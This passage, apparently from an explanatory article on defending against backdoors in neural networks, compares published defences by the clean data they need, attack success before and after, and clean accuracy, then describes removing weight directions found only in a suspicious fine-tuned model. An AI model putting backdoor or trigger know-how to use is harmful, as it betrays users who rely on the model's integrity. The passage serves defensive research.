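| Defence | Clean data | Attacks | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 5% | 8 | 97.3% → 2.2% | 91.3% → 91.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.5% | 8 | 97.3% → 2.9% | 91.3% → 86.4% |
| Yang, Xu and colleagues | 1% | 9 | 96.8% → 0.5% | 95.6% → 95.0% |
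| Xiao and colleagues | 10% | 11 | 97.2% → 2.6% | 92.5% → 92.5% |

The groups used different networks and attacks, so small differences between the rows mean little. With Lin and colleagues' method, using more than 250 clean images mainly helped preserve ordinary accuracy, since attack success was already low at 250. All of these networks were tested after fine-tuning on clean data, which is an easier test than retraining on a few triggered images.

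A defender who has the original weights from before the suspicious fine-tuning may need even less data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned those weights briefly on 64 clean examples and compared the resulting changes with the suspicious model's. They then removed the directions that appeared only in the suspicious model, which reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 of their main tests. On the same BadNets captioning task, fine-pruning left attack success at 0.6% in one model and 96.9% in the other.
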